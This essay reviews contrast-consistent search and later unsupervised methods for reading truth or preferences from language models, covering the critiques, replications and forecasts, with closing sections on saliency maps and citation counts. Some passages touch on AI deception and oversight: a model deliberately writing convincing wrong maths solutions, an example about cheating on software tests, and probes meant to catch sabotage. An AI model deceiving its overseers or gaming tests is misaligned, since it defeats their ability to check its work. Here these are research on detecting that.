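Suppose a model had only two activations, one for the final word and one for truth.

| Text | Activations | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? Yes | (3, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Are cats mammals? No | (−3, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Are cats reptiles? Yes | (3, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Are cats reptiles? No | (−3, 1) | (0, 1) |

The "Yes" texts average (3, 0) and the "No" texts (−3, 0). Subtracting these averages removes the final word and leaves only truth.

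A linear probe, p(x) = σ(θ · φ̃(x) + b), then turns each normalised activation into a probability that the text is true. Having no labels to learn from, CCS chooses θ and b to minimise, on average over all the pairs,

L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the probabilities of the two opposite answers add up to one. A probe could make this loss zero by assigning 0.5 to every answer, so the second term, the confidence loss, pushes one of the two probabilities towards zero.

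If the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No", the consistency loss is (0.9 − (1 − 0.2))² = 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, for a total of 0.05. The total would be 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 if the probe gave 0.5 to both, and 0.64 + 0.81 = 1.45 if it gave 0.9 to both. In the first case, CCS averages its two estimates of the probability that the answer is yes, 0.9 and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and answers yes because the average, 0.85, is above 0.5.

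A probe that gets every question backwards can be just as consistent and confident as one that gets every question right. Burns and colleagues scored both the probe's answers and their opposites against the correct answers and reported the better score, so CCS could never score below 50%. They described a way to choose between the two without labels, using conjunctions of statements, but didn't use it in their evaluation. They also balanced their datasets so that each answer was correct equally often. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) reported that CCS does worse without this balance, so the method may have had a little more supervision than its description suggests.

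### The first results

CCS gained 4 points on average over the models' corrected answers, but the gain varied a great deal between models.

| Model | Own answers, corrected | CCS | Probe trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |

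T5 alone supplies nearly two thirds of the total gain.

Burns and colleagues cared less about accuracy than about finding a method that would keep working when a model's answers became unreliable. To test this, they started some prompts with a series of wrongly answered questions. Most models were robust to this, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA, a version of T5 trained to answer questions, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. It looked as though the model still represented the right answers while giving wrong ones.

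The paper itself contains two reasons for caution. Starting the prompt with correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the model, so the extra text may have lowered accuracy simply because it was unfamiliar. The result also depends on which activations the probe uses. UnifiedQA has an encoder, which processes the question, and a decoder, which writes the answer. CCS's accuracy held up on the encoder's activations, but on the decoder's it fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, nearly as much as the accuracy of the model's own answers.

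The results on transfer were stronger. A probe trained only on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across the datasets, slightly more than probes trained on each dataset separately, so CCS was finding something that different tasks had in common.

### Roger's re-examination

Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, confirmed that a single CCS probe could work across datasets. He thought the research direction was promising but felt that readers had been too enthusiastic, and his experiments gave several reasons for caution.

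Untrained probes with random weights averaged 75% accuracy on some of the easier datasets, partly because the scoring takes the better of the two readings. Burns replied under Roger's post that the random probes' success showed how prominent the difference between true and false is in the activations, and that going from 75% to 95% still removes four fifths of the errors. Both points are fair, but they mean that 50% is the wrong baseline. More recent work, such as *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), includes a random probe for comparison.

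Roger also tested the idea that a model has only a few truth-like features. Burns had guessed in his companion post that a model might represent what is actually true, what a human would say, and not much else of this kind. If so, researchers could list the candidates and choose between them with one to three more bits of information. For instance, on a question too hard for any person, the "human" feature should be near 50%, while the model's own belief should be confident.

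To look for more candidates, Roger trained a CCS probe, then a second one at right angles to the first, and so on. Accuracy declined only slightly over 20 rounds. On UnifiedQA, the first probe scored 92% and the second 91%. Combinations of these probes worked too, so Roger estimated that picking out the right one would take at least 20 bits of information.

Burns had a good answer to this, which is that directions at right angles to each other can classify every text the same way. If every true text has the activations (1, 1, 1) and every false one (−1, −1, −1), for example, each of the three coordinates separates true from false perfectly. Roger's 20 probes may likewise be 20 ways of reading one feature. His experiment shows that CCS doesn't find a unique direction, but it doesn't show that the alternatives would give different answers to a question that matters.

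His measurements of the loss were stronger evidence against the theory behind CCS. A probe that outputs 0.4 for everything has a loss of 0.2² + 0.4² = 0.2. On questions held back from training, CCS probes sometimes did worse than that, because they often rated both answers true or both false. They were still mostly accurate, since they usually gave the correct answer a higher score. Burns replied that accuracy matters more than loss, and that users can include the questions they care about in the training data. That reasonably defends CCS as a way of sorting answers. But if a probe is accurate even on pairs where it is inconsistent, consistency probably isn't what makes it accurate.

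CCS was also less reliable on GPT-J, the model in these experiments most like today's chatbots. Adding "That's right!" after the answer sharply reduced CCS's accuracy, though a probe trained with labels was unaffected and CCS did better when it read an earlier layer. But in 2025, Wen and colleagues got only 53 to 67% from CCS on three benchmarks, even though they reported its best layer on each.

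Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that both CCS and a probe trained with labels failed to generalise "in very basic ways". They argued that such methods would probably fail for conceptual reasons too, even if language models have beliefs.

### Contrast pairs without the consistency loss

If consistency doesn't explain the accuracy of CCS, contrast pairs might. Burns and colleagues had tried a simpler method that takes the difference φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻) for each question and applies principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which data vary most. In the example about cats, the differences are (0, 2) and (0, −2), so PCA picks out the truth coordinate. This method averaged 70.1% accuracy, against 71.2% for CCS. Another method, which looks for a direction that splits the differences into two groups, averaged 70.2%.

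In May 2023 the researcher Scott Emmons pointed to these comparisons and argued that contrast pairs drive the performance of CCS. Farquhar and colleagues report that he found the simpler methods 97 to 98% as effective. Those percentages slightly overstate how close the methods are, because guessing already scores 50%. Measured against the models' own corrected answers, PCA gained 2.9 points and CCS gained 4.0, so about a quarter of the improvement disappears without the CCS loss. Even that quarter may be unrelated to consistency, since CCS also learns the constant b, which PCA lacks.

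PCA isn't wholly independent of the idea behind CCS, however. Let u and v be the values of the two texts along some direction. PCA looks for the direction where (u − v)² is largest on average, and

(u − v)² = u² + v² − 2uv.

The first two terms are large when the values are far from zero, which resembles confidence. The last term increases the total when u and v have opposite signs, which resembles consistency. The researcher Nora Belrose pointed out this decomposition, which makes the similar scores less surprising and shows that PCA on contrast pairs already rewards a loose form of consistency.

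*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) separated the two parts of the CCS loss by training probes on Llama 2 with one part removed. On five datasets where CCS worked well, probes trained for confidence alone scored between 81% and 100%, while probes trained for consistency alone scored between 60% and 70%. The confidence term was there to stop the probe from giving 0.5 to everything, but it also pulls the probe towards directions in which the activations vary a lot.

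They also found that Emmons's point does not always hold. When they read the activations at the full stop after the answer instead of at the answer itself, PCA scored between 51% and 56% on three datasets where CCS scored between 92% and 98%. The differences still contained a direction that tracked truth, but it was the second or fourth strongest, and PCA takes only the first. Emmons was right about the experiments in the original paper, but the CCS loss can improve results a good deal in other settings.

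### A perfect score for any property

Farquhar and colleagues proved that the loss can't tell truth from any other yes-or-no property. Let h be a rule that assigns 1 or 0 to every question, for instance 1 if the question mentions cats and 0 if it doesn't. Now define a probe by

p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h.

The probe's consistency loss is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0. Its confidence loss is min{h, 1 − h}² = 0, because either h or 1 − h is always 0. Its total loss is therefore zero, the lowest possible under CCS. Its verdict is ½[h + (1 − (1 − h))] = h, so it answers yes to every question that mentions cats, including whether they are reptiles, and no to every other question.

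A second theorem covers imperfect probes. For any probe and any set of questions, replacing each probability p with 1 − p for both texts of those questions reverses the verdicts on them but leaves the loss unchanged. The proof uses a corrected loss that treats probabilities near 0 and near 1 as equally confident, which the original loss did not. In the earlier example, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, and the corrected loss is 0.02 before and after the change.

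The theorems describe which probes the loss allows, but they don't establish which one training will find. A probe also has to be linear, so it can find a property such as "mentions cats" only if the activations have a direction for it, and they may not. Truth could still be the property that training finds most easily, but that depends on the model, the prompt and the training method, and the logical argument for CCS no longer gives any reason to expect it.

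### Random words and Alice's opinions

To see what training finds, Farquhar and colleagues ran CCS and simpler methods on three models, with 50 random starts for each method. The largest model was Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters. On ordinary film reviews, the methods distinguished positive from negative well. They then added the word "Banana" to the end of both texts for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the other half. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. PCA now sorted them by the added word, and many CCS probes did so perfectly. Probes trained with labels worked well throughout, so the information about the reviews' sentiment was still present.

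A probe that only detected "Banana" would not have satisfied CCS, because it would give 1 to both texts of a pair that ends in "Banana", for a consistency loss of 1. The probe has to respond to a combination, "positive" with "Banana" or "negative" with "Shed", as in the first theorem. Chinchilla's activations evidently contain a direction for that combination, and subtracting the average activations for "positive" and "negative" doesn't remove it.

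Nobody would leave such words in real data by accident, so the researchers tried an opinion instead. They described Alice in the prompt as an expert whom everyone copies, and added at random that she thought the review was positive or negative. The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. This doesn't prove that the methods had found a representation of her beliefs because, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, a probe might only be detecting whether the answer repeated Alice's word.

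Another experiment tested an opinion that the probe would have to infer. In a task about sorting texts by topic, the prompt explained that Alice always answers wrongly about companies because she dislikes capitalism. On texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes predicted her wrong answer, though they did well on other topics. PCA mostly stayed accurate.

The effects were weaker on T5-FLAN-XXL, a model with extra training in following instructions. Alice had to repeat her opinion several times before the methods detected it, and her view of companies had no clear effect. Attempts to show CCS reporting the mistaken beliefs that go with a political stance gave inconsistent results.

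CCS was also sensitive to ordinary changes in prompt wording. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the methods did better on Chinchilla when the prompt asked for literal and carefully researched answers. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such an instruction shouldn't affect a method that detects knowledge. Burns and colleagues had listed as a limitation that CCS needs the model to be actively evaluating whether the text is true, and the instruction may make it do so. Users would then have to know which prompts have this effect, and without labels they have no obvious way to find out.

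### Salience

The main objection to CCS is that it finds whatever is most salient (most prominent) in the activations. Burns and colleagues had also described truth as a salient feature, and saw it as a strength that CCS could sometimes work after training on a single contrast pair. Their critics accepted this observation but argued that if CCS works because truth happens to be salient in tidy datasets, it will fail wherever something else is more salient. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that normalisation removes the most salient difference within a pair, and CCS then relies on the next most salient one being knowledge.

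Schouten and Bloem found a case where that assumption fails even though no one had added a distraction to the data. COPA, one of the original ten datasets, asks which of two events is the more likely cause or effect of a third. In Llama 2, the direction that contrasted most strongly within COPA's pairs reflected whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant, and it predicted the correct answer only 53% of the time. The second strongest direction predicted it 70% of the time.

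With more capable models, the competing features may be harder to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues reject Burns's guess that only a few features resemble truth. They argue that a model predicts internet text better if it represents what various political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and that each of these sets of beliefs may be as consistent as the model's own. They had little evidence for this argument, and Burns's guess was equally untested.

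In their December 2023 poll, they were more than 95% confident that CCS was unlikely to help directly with alignment strategies, but only 70% confident of this for the wider family of consistency methods. Proofs and experiments supported the first judgement, while the second relied mostly on the argument about other people's beliefs. They named three things that would change their minds: a demonstration that models store their own knowledge differently from that of the characters they simulate, a loss whose logic gives strong reason to expect it to find the model's own knowledge, or an objective test of whether that knowledge is among the features found.

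The claim that consistency singles out truth did not hold up, but contrast pairs have fared better. Farquhar and colleagues thought they might remain a useful interpretability tool, and a detailed review posted under Burns's post in January 2024 credited them with most of the method's success. Comparing two nearly identical texts cancels most of what they share, which often leaves a direction that a simple method can find. Someone still has to work out what that direction represents. Schouten and Bloem recognised sentiment in COPA by reading the examples with the most extreme values, and they identified the second direction as truth by checking it against known answers. That check would be impossible on the superhuman questions CCS was meant for, because nobody would know the answers.

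## Consistency methods after contrast-consistent search

Later researchers have also used contrast pairs on questions where people do have answers. Developers often ask one language model to judge another's writing, for instance by choosing the more coherent of two summaries. Human ratings exist for many such tasks, so a researcher can check the probe against them.

### Reading a model's preferences

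In *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed a model two texts and a sentence saying which was better. They recorded the activations for a contrast pair, with the sentence ending in "1" in one version and "2" in the other. They then applied PCA to the normalised differences instead of using the CCS loss, as Burns and colleagues had done in their simpler alternative to CCS.

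The tests covered four families of chat models, with 0.5 to 123 billion parameters, on three sets of questions about text quality and three about common sense. The probe matched human judgements better than the model's own answers did for every model except the smallest. The comparison was fair because Maiya and colleagues asked the model each question twice, with the options swapped, and averaged the results. Within a family, the probe on a small model almost always beat the answers of much larger models.

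Probes trained on 5,000 labelled examples did better still, and on the Gemma 2 models they also beat fine-tuning with the same number of examples. The unsupervised version is therefore most useful when labels are scarce. It assumes that the model's judgement is the most salient difference within a pair, an assumption Farquhar and colleagues had challenged. The assumption is less risky here because a few human ratings would show if the probe had found something else.

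### CCS as an eigenvalue problem

Schouten and Bloem kept the contrast pair and the consistency requirement but measured consistency differently. Let u and v be the values of a pair's two texts along some direction. CCS searches for a direction where u and v are opposites, so that u + v is close to zero. Any direction along which the activations hardly vary meets this condition automatically.

| Direction | u | v | CCS consistency loss | Relative inconsistency |
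|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00003 | 2 |
| Strong | 3 | −2.5 | 0.0008 | 0.02 |

The CCS consistency loss prefers the weak direction, although it gives both texts the same value. The last column instead compares the inconsistency with the size of the values:

λ = Σ(u + v)² / Σ(u² + v²),

where the sums run over all pairs. This ratio is 0 if the two texts always have opposite values, 1 if their values are unrelated and 2 if they are always equal. In CCS, the confidence term's pull towards large values makes up for this flaw, but at the risk of missing a property that is less prominent.

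Minimising a ratio like this is an eigenvalue problem. Standard algebra solves it exactly and returns a list of directions, each with its own λ. This removes CCS's sometimes severe dependence on random starts. On one dataset that tests whether one sentence follows from another, CCS averaged 71% accuracy over 30 starts, with a standard deviation of 14 points. The new methods were about as accurate as a typical CCS run. They also scored between 93% and 99% on the three datasets where PCA had dropped almost to chance at the final full stop.

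If several directions on the list have a low λ, the pairs differ in more than one consistent way, and a user knows that a single probe can't be trusted. CCS doesn't show this. But the reformulation doesn't solve the problem that, as the theorem shows, an arbitrary property can satisfy the CCS loss. Any property that reliably flips within each pair will have a low λ, and nothing in the algebra identifies which one is truth.

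### Checking a probe with opposite statements

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, kept the whole of CCS, including its loss, and added a check on the finished probe. They paired harmful statements with safe ones, such as "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields". Each statement appears once with "Yes" and once with "No", which gives four texts. One of their two new measures, the contradiction index, is

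CI = p(safe, Yes) × p(harmful, Yes) + p(safe, No) × p(harmful, No).

Suppose the probe gives the safe statement 0.92 with "Yes" and 0.08 with "No", and the harmful statement 0.14 with "Yes" and 0.86 with "No". The index is 0.13 + 0.07 = 0.20. If the probe instead gives the two statements 0.85 and 0.88 with "Yes", and 0.15 and 0.12 with "No", the index is 0.77, because both statements get high values with "Yes".

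The researchers took pairs that differed only by the word "not" and replaced that word with the meaningless "ttt". On the larger models, this changed the average index by 0.32, while switching between negated pairs and a set that included reworded pairs changed it by only 0.07. The probes were evidently responding to the negation.

The index can't show whether a model accepts the safe statements or the harmful ones. In the paper's illustrations, it is 0.17 for a model that accepts the safe ones and 0.20 for a model that accepts the harmful ones, so a user still needs labels to tell the two models apart. The index can expose an incoherent probe, but a low value doesn't prove that a probe has found a belief. A probe that detected whether a statement sounds kind would score just as well, because only one of the two statements sounds kind.

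### Internal coherence maximization

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (June 2025) returned to the larger goal of replacing human labels where people can't supply good ones. Wen and colleagues' algorithm, internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels that make sense together according to the model, without using activations, then fine-tunes the model on those labels.

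Let D be a set of examples xᵢ with labels yᵢ. ICM gives it the score

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D), where P(D) = Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples).

P(D) measures mutual predictability, using the probability the model assigns to each label when its prompt contains all the other labelled examples. I(D) counts logical conflicts, such as two different answers to the same sum both labelled true. The constant α sets the balance between the two and usually starts at 50.

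The paper illustrates the score with four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse. The probabilities below are invented.

| Labels of the four claims | Probability of each label, given the others | P(D) | I(D) | U(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −21 |
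| True, false, true, false | 0.60 | −2.04 | 0 | −102 |
| False, true, true, false | 0.20 | −6.44 | 0 | −322 |
| All true | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −14 |

The first row scores higher than the third because its labels all follow one concept. The second row's labels also follow a consistent pattern, but they are reversed, and the model assigns them a lower probability because it has learned what "harmless" means. CCS could not use word meanings this way to distinguish a good probe from its exact opposite.

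The last row is a problem. If every label is the same, each is easy to predict, and here the penalty for conflicts is too small to matter. (Two pairs conflict, and the formula counts each pair twice.) Wen and colleagues did find that maximising the score left many conflicts in the labels, so the search also repairs them directly:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick another example, preferably one with a logical link to an example that already has a label, and give it the label the model finds most likely.
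3. If this causes a conflict, try every permitted combination of labels for the two examples and keep the one with the best score.
4. Accept the change if the total score rises. If the score falls, accept the change only occasionally, and less often as the search goes on.

Accepting some changes for the worse helps the search escape a bad start. Even when all the initial labels were wrong, final accuracy fell only moderately.

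### ICM against human labels

The table gives test accuracy in per cent for Llama 3.1 models. The second and third columns show the results of fine-tuning on correct labels and on ordinary human labels.

| Task | ICM | Correct labels | Human labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to maths problems (GSM8K) | 77.0 | 78.1 | – | 67.0 |
| Spotting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 90.9 | 92.0 | – | 63.0 |
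| Choosing the better chatbot answer (Alpaca) | 68.0 | – | 65.5 | 53.0 |
| Guessing which blogger is male | 79.7 | 80.5 | – | – |

On the chatbot task, ICM beat labels that each came from a single person, while the correct answer was defined as the majority view of four people. The single-person labels were noisy, and careful human judgement might have done better. The blog task is closer to the intended use, because people scored only about 60% on it.

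Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a reward model, which they then used to train a chat assistant. In the first announcement, an assistant based on Claude 3.5 Haiku outperformed one trained with human labels. The revised paper reports a tie on Claude 4 Sonnet, with the ICM assistant better at chat and safety and worse at maths and code. When the reward models were trained on the same 5,000 comparisons, ICM labels did slightly better than human labels on Haiku and worse on Sonnet. Wen and colleagues expect unsupervised methods to outperform human supervision once models are broadly superhuman, but ICM's advantage on Haiku disappeared on the more capable Sonnet.

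Wen and colleagues also built a task that ICM was bound to fail. They made up a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, generated pairs of poems in which only one mentioned it, and asked the model which was better. ICM did no better than guessing, since nothing in the prompt hinted at the sun. They conclude that ICM can't draw out a concept unless it is already salient to the model. The task doesn't test the more worrying case, in which the right concept is available but a wrong one is more salient.

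### What ICM took from CCS

The paper describes CCS as a leading example of earlier work with the same aim. It adopts the critics' explanation that CCS fails because many prominent features satisfy simple logical rules, and it presents mutual predictability as the solution. ICM therefore draws on what researchers learned from CCS, but it uses no probe, and its score doesn't depend on comparing the activations of two opposite texts.

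ICM selects labels mainly for mutual predictability and uses consistency only to rule out useless solutions, as the confidence term was meant to do in CCS. When Wen and colleagues removed the logical rules, the results on TruthfulQA became only moderately worse, but on the chatbot task the search almost always gave every example the same label. ICM therefore needs consistency for some tasks. Whether it needed CCS is more doubtful, because people can notice without reading Burns and colleagues that two different answers to a sum can't both be right.

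Another experiment makes the two methods look more alike. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (January 2026), Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tried a probe inspired by mutual predictability. On a few datasets it performed about as well as CCS, and both were often close to a probe trained with labels. In hindsight this didn't surprise them, since both probes favour directions that separate the examples by a wide margin. Much of ICM's large lead over CCS in the table may therefore come from fine-tuning the whole model, whereas CCS trains only a linear probe.

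### Cheaper methods and a failed replication

Shrivastava and colleagues mainly wanted to find out which parts of ICM matter. They took the model's first guesses, corrected any that conflicted and fine-tuned on the result. On the maths and chatbot tasks, this nearly matched training on correct labels. On the chatbot task, a prompt containing one example with a random label came within a percentage point of a prompt full of correctly labelled examples. These models evidently needed little more than an example of the task's format, so matching correct labels there is less impressive than it sounds.

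They also found weaknesses in the original experiments. The prompts ended with a stray space, which may have lowered the scores of ICM and the methods it was compared with. On TruthfulQA, where ICM has its best result, the consistency rule grouped answers by whether their correct labels agreed. This leaked some information about the correct labels, because if the model recognised one answer in a group as false, the rule could label the others correctly too.

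When they ran the published code on the chatbot task, the labels' accuracy reached about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had finished. They had confirmed their settings with Wen and colleagues, and other researchers reported similar trouble to them. Stopping at the peak would have helped, but no one can identify the peak without correct labels.

With the full training sets, which are over ten times larger, models trained on correct labels gained about 10 points, while those trained with the simple unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing or collapsed. Shrivastava and colleagues didn't test whether ICM would match the gain from correct labels.

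### A professor's wrong answer

Such datasets also leave out the difficulty that critics of CCS had emphasised, a feature more salient than truth. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, summarise tests that include such a feature. The full paper, *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, covers CCS, PCA and several ways of prompting, but not ICM. The closest substitute is bootstrapping, in which a model labels some examples and then sees those labels in its prompt while it labels more. Earlier work had found that bootstrapped labels were about as accurate as ICM's.

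The main test used maths problems with one correct and one incorrect solution. The researchers added a line saying that the user was unsure but that a professor had given one of the two answers, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra exclamation marks and other punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2, so the loss seems to depend on how significant the distraction is for the model.

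The professor is much like Alice, whose opinions misled CCS in 2023, but another experiment added no distraction. It used real political statements that fact-checkers had rated, chosen so that accuracy was unrelated to political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method followed political leaning, as it should. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, nearly every method still followed political leaning more closely than accuracy.

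The second challenge is unbalanced training data. In the previous section's example about cats, a true "Yes" text had the activations (3, 1) and its false "No" partner had (−3, −1). If "Yes" is the right answer to every training question, these are also the averages for the "Yes" and "No" texts, and subtracting them leaves (0, 0) for both. Normalisation therefore removes the information about truth along with the information about the final word. CCS and PCA got worse when every maths solution in training was correct. By the same reasoning, they should have failed when every solution was incorrect, but they did as well as before or better, and the paper has no explanation.

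A security task shows why the balance of training examples matters in practice. The methods had to rank sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malware. A company looking for sabotage would have plenty of safe examples and few or no malicious ones. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, no unsupervised method had an AUC above 0.75. A probe trained on labelled statements about which number is larger scored 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter Llama but only 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter version, so training on easy questions isn't reliable either.

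The third challenge mixed maths with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would be confident about the maths and unsure about the opinions. The researchers measured this by the share of variation in scores that came from the maths, with 100% as the ideal and 50% for a method that treats both alike. No unsupervised or easy-to-hard method reached 60%. The researchers concede that the mixture is unrealistic, and that some methods, including CCS, were partly telling the two datasets apart.

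They also tried two possible remedies. One trains a probe on both the CCS loss and easy labelled questions, in the hope that the labels will exclude the wrong concepts. The other combines 128 or 256 different probes, in case truth is among the things they detect even if it isn't the most salient. Each helped in some cases. On the political statements, for example, only combined PCA probes avoided the influence of political leaning. Neither remedy worked reliably across the three challenges.

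For safety, the conditions in which the methods failed matter more than their average scores. A developer who uses an unsupervised method to catch an AI breaking the law in ways people wouldn't notice has no correct labels to check the method against. If the method started tracking something else, the developer wouldn't find out until the failure caused harm.

### Coherence as a short description

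A theoretical paper from January 2026 offers a reason to expect coherent answers to be accurate. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, define the coherence of a set of answers a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on as

χ = log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + log₂ P(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + …

Each answer depends on the ones before it, whereas in ICM each depends on all the others. The sum is the log of the probability the model assigns to the whole set.

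The most coherent set of answers can differ from the set formed by choosing the most likely answer to each question. In the paper's example, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The other 70% never use mayonnaise and are split among four combinations of other sauces, with 17.5% each. Mustard is more likely than mayonnaise on burgers, at 35% to 30%, and ketchup is more likely than mayonnaise on fries, but the most likely pair is mayonnaise on both.

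By a standard result in information theory, −χ is also the number of bits needed to write the answers down, using the model as the codebook. Suppose that N questions, chosen at random, have known answers. With probability 1 − δ, a set's accuracy on those questions differs from its accuracy on all the questions by at most

√[(−2χ + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N].

With 1,000 known answers and δ = 0.05, a set that takes 20 bits to describe has an overall accuracy within 15 percentage points of its measured accuracy. For a set that takes 100 bits, the margin is 32 points. The margin is smaller for shorter descriptions because few sets have them, so it is unlikely that one of those sets would fit all the known answers and be wrong elsewhere. In this sense coherence acts as regularisation, a penalty that stops a model from fitting its data too closely.

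The guarantee needs known answers, which unsupervised methods are meant to do without. Qiu and colleagues reply that the model already absorbed many answers in its original training, and suggest that maximising coherence alone can have the same effect as using those answers directly. They label this a conjecture and support it with an informal argument. They did prove that the codebook closest to the process that produced the true answers maximises a lower bound on accuracy in the worst cases, but they acknowledge that other kinds of regularisation might do better in practice.

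One objection is that a conspiracy theory can be coherent too. Qiu and colleagues answer that most coherent falsehoods contradict the model's training text, so the model assigns them low probability. This answer works for eccentric beliefs but much less well for popular mistakes, which appear often in the training text and are easy to predict from one another. Human labels would also be wrong in those cases, so they are where an unsupervised method is most needed. The paper leaves open whether coherence and training together can identify the truth.

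Its experiments are small but instructive. In one, a very weak model judged GPT-5's solutions to hard maths problems, some of which GPT-5 had deliberately made wrong but convincing. The weak model preferred the deceptive solutions when it judged each one alone. The honest ones scored higher when the researchers measured how well solutions to related problems predicted one another. Real deception might be harder to detect this way than deception written on request.

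In another experiment, a model with a billion parameters repeatedly revised its answers to 100 maths problems to make them more coherent. Its average accuracy rose from 25% to 36% after 40 rounds. If the researchers had stopped each run at its best round, the average would have been 46%. Part of that gap comes from picking the best of 40 noisy results, but the researchers also saw answers become repetitive or unnatural when the model revised too far for coherence. They recommend stopping when accuracy begins to decline, which again requires someone to know the answers.

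### The 2023 forecasts

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues were more than 95% confident that CCS was unlikely to help alignment directly, and 70% confident that the same was true of the wider class of consistency methods. They set no deadline for this forecast and didn't define direct help. A method could reasonably count as helping directly if a developer relies on it to train or check a real system, on judgements that people can't make reliably, and gets better results than the alternatives would give with similar resources.

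CCS has not come near that standard. The preference probes no longer use its loss, and they work best on tasks where people can supply labels. The eigenvalue version and the polarity check help researchers understand probes, but researchers can't use either to determine which direction represents truth. CCS itself was among the methods that performed poorly in the 2026 tests. The forecast of more than 95% looks right.

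ICM is the strongest challenge to the 70% forecast, if it counts as a consistency method, since its logical rules contribute little to its results. It beat individual human labels on one task and human ability on another, and it was used to train a competent assistant. But that assistant was experimental, and it only matched human labels on average and did worse on maths and code. Wen and colleagues think people would still have to write the principles a model should follow and check that it interprets them as intended. None of the papers describes a deployed system that depends on ICM, or tests ICM against a salient falsehood such as the professor's answer.

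Someone who gave the wider class a 30% chance in 2023 has little reason to change that estimate much. ICM made the aim look more achievable than CCS did, but in later tests the original obstacle remained for nearly every method tried, including methods that don't use activations.

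## How to measure the lasting value of a discounted result

We can judge whether a discounted result had lasting value in several ways, though all of them can mislead. We can use forecasts, like those about consistency methods, or look at whether people still use the result, how often they cite it, and how much it adds to the best alternative.

### Saliency maps and continued use

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that mattered most to a model's classification. The simplest kind shows the gradient, which measures how much the model's score would change if each pixel changed slightly. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether such maps depend on the model at all. They replaced a model's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained a second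 model on the same images with shuffled labels. If a map explains what a model has learned, it should change in both tests.

Two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced almost the same maps no matter how much of the network was random. Their maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without using a trained model. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed the test. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result, because the positive and negative values in the map changed but a person could still make out the bird in the photograph.

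Researchers kept making saliency maps, some perhaps out of habit, but others with good reason, because some of the methods had passed the random-weights test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) ran the test on its own new maps, which changed as they should. The methods that failed can also be defended, because *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome of the test depends on the images. If a picture contains only one object, a map may outline it whatever the model has learned. On images with two objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right one and passed.

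Counting users doesn't distinguish people who never heard about the failure from people who chose a method that passed. Anthropic's use of SAE features in its audits is similarly ambiguous evidence of their value, because a laboratory that has already trained SAEs can consult them with little extra effort.

### What a citation records

Citations are easy to count, but researchers cite papers for many reasons. Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2020), in *Status drives how we cite*, asked 9,380 authors how much particular references had influenced their research choices. Respondents reported little or no influence for 54% of the references. The share with a major influence rose from about 6% for references with one citation to about 21% for those with 10,000. A citation to a famous paper is therefore more likely to reflect a major influence than a citation to an obscure one, but most citations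 to famous papers still don't.

Dependent reuse, where the later method would not work without the earlier idea, is rarer still. *What Do Citation Counts Measure?* (2019), a review of research on citations, describes a study that used a looser standard and found that only 69 of 465 citations meaningfully used or extended the earlier work.

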